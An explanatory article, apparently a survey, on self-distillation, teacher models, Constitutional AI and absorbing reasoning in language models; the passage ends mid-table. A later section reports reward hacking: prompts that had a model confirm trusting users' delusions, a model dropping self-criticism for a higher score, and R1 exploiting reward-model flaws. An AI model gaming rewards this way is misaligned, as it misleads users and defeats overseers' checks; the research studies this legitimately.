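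Finding y*(x), the model's most likely complete answer, is hard because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins an answer with "Add" 60% of the time and "Factor" 40% of the time. After "Add", three continuations are equally likely, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.2. After "Factor", it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an "Add" answer, even though the "Factor" answer is more likely. A developer can find the "Factor" answer by sampling several complete answers and keeping the one with the highest probability, and can then fine-tune the model on it.

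This works only if the answer turns up in the sample. Huang and colleagues measure how likely that is with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

For one prompt, the model needs 1/π attempts on average to produce its most likely answer, or 2.8 attempts in the example. C is the average of 1/π over all prompts, so a few prompts with very low π can dominate it. If the most likely answer has a probability of one in a million on 1% of prompts, C is at least 10,000.

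They prove that, in the worst case, any method that works by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples m of at least about

m ≳ C log|Π| / [ε² (1 + log(C/ε))]

where |Π| is the number of models in the class under consideration. The cost therefore grows almost in proportion to C. Sampling and fine-tuning, as in the example, comes close to this minimum.

An algorithm that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the bound's dependence on C if the models have enough structure. For one simple class of models, whose scores are linear in d parameters, this can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential in d to polynomial. Real language models are far more complicated, so this result suggests only that poor coverage may not be a final barrier.

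According to the theory, self-training alone can't add new knowledge, but it could still produce large gains. When Huang and colleagues sampled fifty answers to each question, the models almost always produced at least one correct answer, although several of the tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where guessing helps. They then fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most likely of its fifty answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 19% higher, in relative terms, than the original model's when the original took the most likely token at each step. The gain on school arithmetic was under 2%. Both gains were measured at the best checkpoint in each run.

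The theorems do not guarantee that the most likely answer is correct. In some experiments, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so selecting by probability favoured answers that left out the reasoning.

The theory also applies only weakly to a teacher with a verified solution or a test result in its prompt, because that text contains information from outside the model. It applies best to a model that learns only from its own answers or a general instruction.

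### Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers

The other argument for outside teachers is that developers keep using them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by DeepSeek-AI, made the practice popular. The company trained a large reasoning model, R1, mainly by reinforcement learning. It then used R1 to help produce 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest covering tasks such as writing, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek-AI used ordinary fine-tuning to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on these examples. This is off-policy distillation from text alone, without R1's probabilities.

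DeepSeek-AI also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without R1. It trained a 32B Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and compared it with the 32B model trained on R1's examples. The figures are percentages correct on a single attempt.

| 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | LiveCodeBench |
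|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward methods that appear in the model's own attempts, and a much larger model may find useful methods that a smaller one rarely tries. This fits DeepSeek-AI's early experiments, in which reinforcement learning on a 7B and a 16B model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. But size is not the only factor, because a 7B model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version.

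Later work got much better results from the same approach. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model on 448,000 examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. It scored 88.5% on AIME 2024, well above R1's 32B student, though it also started from a newer base model. Part of the improvement came from sampling more varied answers from the teacher. In a test with 50,000 examples, this raised the student's score on AIME 2025 by 4.2 points, even though those examples were harder for the student to fit. To reduce exposure bias, Yan and colleagues also cut off some of the student's own answers partway and had the teacher finish them.

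### Larger teachers in Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used large models to train small ones, with 0.6B to 30B parameters, in two phases. The small models first learned from answers written by larger teachers. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a 32B or 235B teacher. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for small models that also take images as input.

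To compare the second phase with reinforcement learning, the team started both from the same 8B checkpoint and used only mathematics and programming problems. The figures in brackets give the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | – |
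| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. The Qwen team also takes the figures in brackets as a sign that the teacher expanded what the student could do, while reinforcement learning only made it more reliable. This is weak evidence, because each AIME has thirty problems and the rise amounts to one extra problem in each year's exam.

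*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examined the same issue in more detail by distilling Qwen3-8B into models of 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B parameters. In all 27 combinations of student size, training route and test, the student's single-attempt accuracy after training stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. Problems the student had never solved before training made up 23% to 60% of the tests, depending on the student, but accounted for at most an eighth of the gain. The main exception was the 4B model in thinking mode, which solved 70% of AIME 2026 problems at least once in 48 attempts after training, up from 40% before.

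So an outside teacher can also do little more than sharpen its student, at least when the student writes the training text. The teacher's preference for a good method doesn't help if the student never reaches a point where it could choose that method. *Solving Without Stopping* found a clear case of this in thinking mode, where small students often failed to end their reasoning. When a student did stop, the teacher usually agreed. But in a typical answer that reached the length limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million, so the student got almost no guidance on where to stop.

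### Teachers of the same size

An outside teacher need not be larger than its student. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, learned partly from earlier versions of itself. *GLM-5* (2026) describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for work with software tools, and for general conversation. Each new stage can damage skills learned in earlier ones, so the developers added a final stage of on-policy distillation to recover them. The teachers were the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and the problems came from those teachers' own training sets. As in SDPO, the teacher's score for each token replaces GRPO's advantage. The distillation stage needs only one attempt per problem, while the reasoning stage used 32, because it doesn't compare rewards across a group of attempts.

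DeepSeek-AI used specialists. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO. A single student then wrote answers and learned from more than ten of these teachers by minimising

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D(p_θ ‖ qᵢ)

where p_θ is the student, qᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is its weight. This is reverse KL, and DeepSeek-AI computed it over the full vocabulary because estimates from single tokens often made training unstable. In its previous model, a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks had done this job. Distillation replaced that stage entirely.

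Xu (2026) explains why developers came to prefer this arrangement. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can shorten reasoning and harm open-ended writing, while training on human preferences can make a model worse at following strict instructions. Training each specialist separately and combining them afterwards avoids some of these conflicts. Xu finds the same general approach in four reports from the first four months of 2026. One of the four models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, can also combine the teachers' token scores with rewards for correct results (*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

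Hugging Face observes that most of these specialists are no larger than the student. Their advantage comes from reinforcement learning, which has changed their weights, and a self-teacher lacks it. This supports a narrower version of the view, that a model needs a teacher with different training but not necessarily a larger one. It also means that much of what the teacher passes on came originally from verifiers. The specialist learned it from millions of verdicts, and another model can learn it quickly from the specialist.

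A much stronger teacher may even be a disadvantage. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the "Gap Curse", their term for a small student learning less well because it cannot imitate a sophisticated teacher's reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to adapt a 3B Qwen2.5 teacher to its 0.5B student, rewarding the teacher for being both correct and close to the student. The student then averaged 45.5% on four reasoning tests, compared with 39.2% after learning from the original teacher. The teacher itself had improved by only 1.5 points, so most of the student's gain probably came from the better match. A self-teacher starts with a closer match than any separate model could, which partly makes up for its lack of skill.

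### New information without a teacher

The best reply to the ceiling argument is that a model can get new information without a teacher. R1 is an example, because its predecessor, R1-Zero, started from a base model and learned by reinforcement learning alone, with one reward for correct answers and another for the right format. It had no examples of reasoning to copy. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sharpening theory does not apply to this training, because the answer key is outside the model.

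Verifiers work less well on problems far beyond the model's ability. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, when both outcomes are equally likely. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the verdicts carry none. Zhipu AI used stronger models to choose suitable problems. In mathematics and science, it kept problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve. The developer of the strongest model can't filter problems this way because it has no stronger model to use.

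Many tasks also lack a reliable verifier. DeepSeek-AI found that automatic checks worked well for short, definite answers but much less well for open-ended writing, so for general requests it had to train separate reward models on examples of better and worse answers. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them led the model to exploit flaws in the reward models.

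A worked solution can help when a model fails every attempt at a problem and a pass/fail check gives it no information about how to improve. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) took a Qwen3-8B model that had stopped improving and selected 197 problems it had failed in all of 64 attempts. The method uses the reference solution and the model's failed attempts to guide a self-teacher, and revises the guidance until an attempt passes the check. It keeps the teacher's steps close to ones the student might write without help, so that the answer does not refer to a hint the student has never seen. The model reached verified solutions to 147 of the 197, without any change to its weights or help from a stronger model. These solutions can then serve as training data. The result shows that a model can sometimes solve a problem with guidance after failing it 64 times, though it does not show that the model could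 solve similar problems alone.

When there is no worked solution, new text can serve a similar purpose. In *GATES* (2026), the self-teacher answers questions with a relevant document in its prompt, and the student learns to answer them without the document. The document gives the teacher the kind of advantage that usually comes from a larger model. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) uses passages retrieved by a search system and, before training on them, estimates how much new information each search can offer. Both methods can add facts that are not in the model's weights, which sharpening cannot do.

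Tools can also produce answers that the model could not have worked out reliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that self-improvement works best when answers are easy to check, and that repeated self-distillation without new data helps only up to a point. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a model writes small programs that simulate causes and effects. A checker rejects the faulty ones, and running the rest produces questions with correct answers. The model does not have to work out those answers itself, but the questions come only from simulators it writes, so it will learn nothing from additional programs once they stop requiring new kinds of calculation.

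## The case that supervision has moved into the prompt

OPSD, SDPO and GATES need no outside teacher, but each relies on text from outside the model, such as verified solutions, test results or documents. The third view of self-distillation is that this text is outside supervision in another form.

Replacing labels with text can still save a great deal of work, because a label covers one answer while a written rule can affect the answers to thousands of questions. Two early projects tried this with rules about conduct.

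### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had trained its early assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Workers compared tens of thousands of pairs of answers, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that the preference model scored highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the comparisons about harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

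The starting model had learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

1. The model answers by recommending an app for the purpose.
2. A pre-written instruction asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
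3. A second instruction asks for a new version without the harmful content. The model now advises against hacking.
4. The researchers delete everything except the user's request and the new answer, and fine-tune a model on the pair.

Each request went through steps 2 and 3 four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The student's training data left out the principles and critiques, so this is a form of context distillation. But the student started with the weights of a raw pretrained model, not those of the helpful model that wrote the revisions.

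In a second stage, the fine-tuned student wrote two answers to each request, and another model, instead of human judges, chose the better one according to a principle. A preference model learned from these judgements, and reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

The researchers wrote sixteen principles for each stage, without designing them very carefully. These principles replaced only the labels on harm. The researchers still used 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, along with 42,496 requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers and 140,335 more written by a model.

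Crowdworkers judged the first-stage model less harmful than the helpful model, but more harmful than one trained by RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the RLHF model had learned from earlier workers who rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues also dropped the prompt distillation that Askell and colleagues had introduced, because reinforcement learning improved the models much more.

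### Principle-driven self-alignment

Constitutional AI needed a model that people had already trained to follow instructions. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) started instead from LLaMA-65B, a raw text predictor, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary.

The base model first generated questions from 175 hand-written sample tasks and 20 types of question that a fixed model is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events. Each question then went into a prompt with sixteen principles and five worked examples. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. Under the label "internal thoughts", the assistant writes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on candour and dated knowledge apply, then answers accordingly. The base model followed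 this pattern with its own questions, choosing the relevant principles before it answered.

After filtering out poor answers, Sun and colleagues had 258,878 question-answer pairs. They removed the principles, examples and internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the base model on what was left. The model learned to answer as if it had consulted the principles, without writing out any reasoning about them, and each question needed about 1,800 fewer prompt tokens. In a final stage, they used another hand-written prompt to get longer answers from the trained model, then trained the base model to give such answers by default.

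Sun and colleagues count fewer than 300 lines of human input, compared with about 77,000 annotations for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They leave out 910 question-and-answer pairs, adapted from another project, that helped the model identify itself correctly.

Sun and colleagues used the test of about two hundred response pairs that Askell and colleagues had begun. Before the final stage, Dromedary chose the better response in 91% of the harmlessness pairs, up from 71% for LLaMA. There were only about fifty such pairs, so the difference is roughly ten pairs. Dromedary's overall score was 85%, compared with 77% for LLaMA and 87% for ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model did better on such tests than the base model with the principles in its prompt. The fine-tuned model still sometimes made up information, which violated those principles.

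### What later methods take from outside

Methods for reasoning tasks put other kinds of text in the prompt. *P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic search to write instructions for problems that the model usually fails. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) has a larger model criticise each attempt step by step. In *Flux-OPD* (2026), models extract lessons from their own experience.

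| Method | Text in the prompt | Other outside input | What it does without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | Human-written principles; the model's own critiques | Human-written requests; human labels for helpfulness | Human labels for harm |
| Self-alignment (Sun and colleagues) | Human-written principles and worked examples | Sample tasks | Preference labels; an assistant to copy |
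| OPSD (Zhao and colleagues) | Verified solutions | None | Marks on the student's attempts |
| SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) | Error messages; the student's successful attempts | Software tests or answer checks | Written solutions |
| Instruction-conditioned exploration (Dilkes and colleagues) | Five instructions proposed by Claude models | Answer key | Solutions to individual problems |
| P²O (Lu and colleagues) | Instructions found by automatic search | Answer key | Written solutions; a stronger model, in one version |
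| Step-by-step critique (Kara and Ersoy) | Critiques by a 32B model | Reference solutions, shown to the critic | Human marks for each step |
| On-policy context distillation (Ye and colleagues) | Lessons the model wrote from its own answers | Problems and games; scored games for choosing a list of lessons in Sokoban | An answer key when writing the lessons |
| *Flux-OPD* | Lessons the models extracted | Short general instructions for extracting them | Human-written knowledge of the subject |

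Most of these methods still need an outside source of correctness, such as an answer key, a test suite or a reference solution. The last two methods come closest to not needing one, but a model that writes lessons from its own unchecked answers may be trained on its own mistakes.

### Updates that people can read

People can inspect supervision when it is written as text. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even when a developer publishes them. A list of principles states the aims of training in a form anyone can read.

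One proposal would extend this advantage to skills that models now learn by reinforcement learning. The developer would search for advice that raises the model's score on a task when placed in its prompt, using the same problems and scoring program as reinforcement learning. A person would read the best advice and could edit or veto it. On-policy self-distillation would then train the model to behave as though the approved advice were always in its prompt. The developer would repeat this for each new skill, perhaps thousands of times, and every change to the weights would be based on text that people can read.

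This would matter most when the scoring program has a flaw. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that exploit the flaw (reward hacking), and the trick becomes part of weights that nobody can read. The proposed search might find the same trick, but it would have to write the trick into the prompt as advice, which a reviewer could delete before training.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether such tricks show up in the text. They used GEPA, a method that improves a prompt by trial and error. One model attempts tasks with the current prompt, then a stronger model reads the attempts and their scores and proposes a revision. The three tasks had deliberately flawed scoring. In one, the model scored well by agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if records of earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically. A prompt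 from this task, which Biddulph prints in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, sets out the whole scheme, dividing users into sceptics and believers and telling the model to debunk a sceptic's suspicion and confirm a believer's.

In all three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking more consistently than the reasoning traces of models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning did. When another model deleted the instructions that encouraged hacking, hacking fell and performance by the intended standard rose.

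Some features of the experiment made the exploits easier to find. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the prompt-writing model to look for exploits, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them. They report that prompts kept their advantage over reasoning traces without this instruction. They also told the editing model which exploit to remove. All the exploits were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so the traces were less likely to mention them. They did not distil the edited prompts into the weights, so they tested only the first half of the proposal.

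### Who writes the text, and who can check it

In both early projects, a few researchers chose the principles. Both teams said a wider range of people should be involved in future, and Sun and colleagues doubted that any one set would suit every community. Outsiders can object to the principles once they are published, but have no power to change them.

For reasoning tasks, a program may write the instructions. Lu and colleagues' method is close to the proposal but has no human reader. It selects problems that the model solved at most once in six attempts, and GEPA evolves instructions for them. The model then attempts the problems with these instructions and trains on the results as though it had seen only the questions. Each round of the search produces about forty instructions, which a person could read. Training on 5,000 problems, with six attempts at each and ten passes through the data,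 produces 300,000 attempts, too many to review by hand.

Privileged context is much harder to supervise because every problem or attempt has its own text. In Constitutional AI, the model wrote four critiques for each of 182,831 requests, or more than 730,000 in total. The case for better oversight therefore applies mainly to scaffolding prompts, where one short text affects many answers.

Even a short text may be hard to judge. The mathematician Terence Tao set up a contest to write advice that helps a model decide whether one algebraic equation implies another. One leading entry consisted mostly of coded rules about how often and where each variable appears. Anyone can read these rules, but many came with no justification, so a reviewer would have to work out independently whether they were sound.

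### Whether optimisation can make the text misleading

GEPA writes prompts in ordinary language, but other search methods can produce strings of tokens that look meaningless and still control a model's behaviour. Even with GEPA, Biddulph and Carroll found a few prompts that encouraged hacking indirectly. Sometimes the editing model removed the main description of the trick, but the remaining phrases still caused some hacking.

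A prompt can also look harmless because the model misbehaves without being told to. One of the three tasks asked the model to build a chain of words and then criticise its own answer, and the model could score higher by leaving out the criticism. In an early version of this task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt contained, so the search didn't have to add an instruction against it, and a reviewer who read the optimised prompt would have found nothing wrong.

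Human review could make the problem worse if the search continues after each veto. Reviewers would remove the harmful advice they recognise and leave any they miss, so over many rounds the search could favour misleading text even though nobody intended to deceive.

In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three tasks, it was also true that no prompt scored as well as reinforcement learning. A developer who wants the better performance may add reinforcement learning back, which would change the model in ways that no text explains.

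### Whether the text determines what the model learns

Distillation passes on every effect the prompt has on the teacher's behaviour, including unintended ones. For example, the prompt in the last stage of Sun and colleagues' training was meant to produce longer answers, but Dromedary's accuracy on the miscellaneous response pairs fell from 88% to 81%, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 72%.

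Text can also accompany an improvement without causing it. In Constitutional AI, the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the critiques or changing the number of principles made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores.

Kara and Ersoy show how much the form of the text in the self-teacher's prompt matters. When they trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model on difficult mathematics problems, the student reached 30.6% accuracy with a reference solution in that prompt and 35.8% with a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones. The test had only thirty problems, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint. The critic had seen the same reference solution, so much of the difference probably came from how it presented the information. When the critic stated that a step was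 correct without copying it, the self-teacher tended to give lower probabilities to the words in that step, so training on this feedback would discourage reasoning that the critic had marked as correct.

Instructions that work better in the prompt do not always train a better student. Lu and colleagues compared instructions written by the model's original version with instructions written by Kimi K2, a much stronger model. In one experiment with a 4B student, Kimi K2's instructions worked better in the prompt, but the student trained with them averaged 58.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 63.0% for the student trained with self-written instructions. A student trained by GRPO with the same number of attempts averaged 54.9%. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model more easily absorbs advice close to its own way of reasoning.

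The same text can also affect two models differently. The five instructions that Dilkes and colleagues used raised a 1.7B model's average accuracy by 5% (relative) over ordinary reinforcement learning, but did not improve a 4B model. A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader could find in the training data (see the section on values). A reviewer who approves the text therefore still has to test the trained model, including on tasks the text does not mention.

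## Can reasoning be absorbed so that the model no longer writes it out?

Most of the methods described so far remove text from the prompt, but the student still writes out its steps, as Dilkes and colleagues' student does. A more ambitious aim is to remove the steps too, so that the model reasons at length during training and afterwards gives only the answer. The main attraction is that the model would take less compute to run. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the tokens reasoning models generate are in the trace.

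Write x for the question, z for the trace and a for the answer. A teacher that reasons before answering gives each answer the probability

q(a | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) q(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every trace the teacher might write. The student has to produce these probabilities from x alone. Suppose seven in ten of the teacher's traces for the odd-number question end in 400, and the others end in various wrong answers. A perfect student would give 400 a probability of 0.7 before writing anything. If it always chose its most likely answer, it would get this question right every time, while the teacher would get it right seven times in ten. But the training target contains only the answer, so the student has to find its own way of computing it.

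### Removing the scratch-pad

In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, the teacher's prompt adds detailed instructions, and sometimes examples, to the question. The teacher writes its steps in a "scratch-pad", then answers. A simple program discards the steps, and the student trains to give the same answer from its shorter prompt.

They used the method to absorb instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, but only the reasoning experiments removed written steps. When given instructions, an 11B model averaged 43.4 on ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers. Without instructions, it averaged 9.0 before training and 34.7 afterwards.

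The worked examples came from SPIDER, a test of turning English questions into SQL, a database query language. With eight examples in its prompt, a 6.7B model got 28.2% of the queries right. After distillation it got 27.9% with no examples, compared with 18.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight. The paper is often cited for this 9% gain, which is in percentage points. The gain probably arose because the prompted teacher could write and answer many new questions for the student to train on, while ordinary fine-tuning had only the eight examples. The student still wrote every query in full, so the result is not evidence that a model can do without its reasoning.

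The evidence that a model can absorb its reasoning comes from addition. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 500 sums worked out step by step. With the steps, it got 93% of eight-digit sums right. When it had to answer directly, the student got 0% right before distillation and 95% after. On the same data, a model that learned the steps first and direct answers afterwards reached 72%, and one that learned both together reached 61%.

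The gain was much smaller in a general-purpose model. When Snell and colleagues mixed the sums into the 11B model's training, its direct accuracy on eight-digit addition rose only from 1% to 17%. Some of the skill carried over to simple word problems that needed an addition, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%.

### Prompted procedures that a larger model absorbed

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the same idea at Meta with Llama-2-70B-chat. The title borrows psychologists' terms for deliberate thought (System 2) and automatic thought (System 1). The researchers chose four prompting procedures that make a model write something before it answers:

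- Rephrase and Respond has the model restate the question in more detail and then answer the new version.
- System 2 Attention has it rewrite the question without irrelevant or biased material.
- Branch-Solve-Merge, used for judging which of two responses is better, has it list criteria, score the responses on each one separately and combine the scores.
- Chain-of-thought prompting tells it to work step by step.

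Yu and colleagues had no answer key, so they chose the training data by checking whether the model's answers were consistent. For tasks with short answers, they ran the procedure several times on each question, kept the majority answer and dropped questions without a majority. For judging tasks, they ran it twice with the two responses in opposite orders and kept only the cases where the same response won both times. They then fine-tuned the model to give the chosen answers directly.

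| Procedure | Task | Direct answer | With the procedure | After distillation | Tokens written, before and after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 42, 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 112, 50 |
| System 2 Attention | Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 147, 56 |
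| Branch-Solve-Merge | Agreeing with human judges | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 2,118, 4 |
| Chain of thought | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 270, 18 |

The first three columns of figures are percentages. For the direct answers in mathematics, the prompt included eight questions with their answers.

Much of the student's large gain over its teacher on last letters came from practice. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5% without any rephrasing to learn from. Filtering by majority vote also helped, since training on unfiltered answers produced with rephrasing gave only 87.5%. The judging result is stronger evidence that a student can surpass its teacher, because the distilled judge also agreed with people more often than its teacher did on a second, unfamiliar set of questions (72.4% against 64.5%) and changed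 its verdict less often when the order of the responses changed.

Distillation failed in mathematics. The student scored only 7%, although 57% of the training answers were correct, so errors in those answers cannot explain the failure. Rewriting a question or weighing two responses against a few criteria may take only a few operations that the network can do internally, while a school mathematics problem needs a series of results, each calculated from the one before.

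### Why some steps have to be written

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A model with 40 layers can therefore do at most 40 sequential rounds of calculation before it produces its next token. A longer question lets the model do more calculation in parallel but does not add rounds. Writing out reasoning adds rounds because each written token goes back in as input and passes through the whole stack. With 500 tokens of written reasoning, the model can do up to 20,000 rounds in sequence.

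Multiplication shows where this matters. Number the digits of the two factors a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … from the right. The digit c_k of the product, and the carry r_k to the next place, are

s_k = Σ a_i b_j over all i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋

For 983 × 43, the sums s₀ to s₃ are 9, 36, 59 and 36. Carrying from right to left gives 9, then 6 carry 3, then 2 carry 6, then 42, so the product is 42,269. This takes six single-digit products. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, and multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes 400, but the model's number of layers stays the same. Models also normally write the leading digit first, although it can depend on every carry to its right. Addition is easier because each place needs only two digits and a carry, which may be why Snell and colleagues' small model could absorb it.

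*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model's attempt at this problem. The model wrote all six partial products correctly, from 36,000 down to 9. The format then required it to add them without writing any running totals, and its answer, 43,992, was wrong. It had learned the multiplication facts and how many zeros each product needed, but it failed at the only stage where it had to do several steps without writing them out.

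A model can have enough layers to do a calculation and still fail to learn it from ordinary training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small models to multiply four-digit numbers, with the digits written in reverse so that the easiest came first. After ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, a two-layer model and a twelve-layer model both got less than 1% right. They also trained a two-layer model with the working included, removing some of it from the beginning at each pass through the data until only the question and answer were left. This model got 100% right, so two layers were enough for the calculation.

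With ordinary training, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten of the sixteen products, and the model had not learned to combine information from so many places. When the researchers added a second training target that made the model's internal state encode the running sum at each digit, the model learned to multiply perfectly without ever seeing written steps.

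So failure to absorb a skill, as in Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, does not prove that the skill cannot be absorbed. But the successful methods needed help that is easy to supply for multiplication, where a program can generate the working in a fixed format and calculate every running sum. A model's free-form reasoning about an unfamiliar problem provides no such list of intermediate results to train on. The number of layers also still limits how much reasoning the model can do without writing it out. This limit is most severe when each step needs the result of the last, and fairly mild for multiplication because the model can compute the partial products in parallel.

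### What recent models can absorb

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested absorption across a much wider range of tasks, using questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The model reasoned about each question twice, and the researchers averaged its probabilities for the options at the end of the two traces. This average estimates the sum at the start of this section. The researchers then trained the same model to match the average at the first token of its answer, without writing a trace. The training did not use the correct answers.

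On a benchmark of about 11,000 questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.8% without thinking and 79.5% with it. After training, it scored 79.2% without writing any reasoning and took about a tenth of a second on a typical question. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B went from 61.4% to 71.9%, slightly above the 70.7% it reached by thinking. Some of this improvement came from reading the option probabilities directly instead of having the model write an answer, which already helped the untrained 27B model. But on newly written questions, the trained model scored about seven points higher than the untrained model read the same way, so it had absorbed something useful. Its probabilities were also more realistic, differing from its actual accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the thinking model.

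These averages combine very different results across tasks. The trained 27B model kept most of the benefit of thinking when recognising what a user wants, classifying emotions and judging whether a request is harmful. It kept a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests of difficult academic questions. Duan and colleagues explain that reasoning on the first group mostly involves weighing the evidence for each option, and the result fits into one set of probabilities. The academic questions often need intermediate results, which a single pass through the network did not reproduce even after training on the final answers. Yu and colleagues found much the same division two years earlier with an older model.

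Kalwar and colleagues trained a student to solve school mathematics problems with much shorter reasoning, but it still wrote out steps. They gave the self-teacher a complete reasoning trace in its prompt and trained the student, with thinking mode off, to match the self-teacher, using reverse KL on the student's own answers. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 94% with thinking mode on, writing about 2,300 tokens per problem. The student scored 92% with nearly 300 tokens, enough for a short worked solution. Before this training, the same model with thinking mode off had already scored 86% with about 260 tokens.

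The other task, graph colouring, asks the model to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Solving it often requires trying a colour, finding a conflict and going back. After the same training, the student skipped straight to an answer of about 70 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 29% to 12%, while the thinking teacher scored 92%. Students that absorbed only part of the reasoning trace did better than the teacher, but they still wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning.

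Kalwar and colleagues take this as a sign that a model cannot fully absorb the reasoning for graph colouring. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning complicates that conclusion. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B after each kind of training when the whole trace is left out.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
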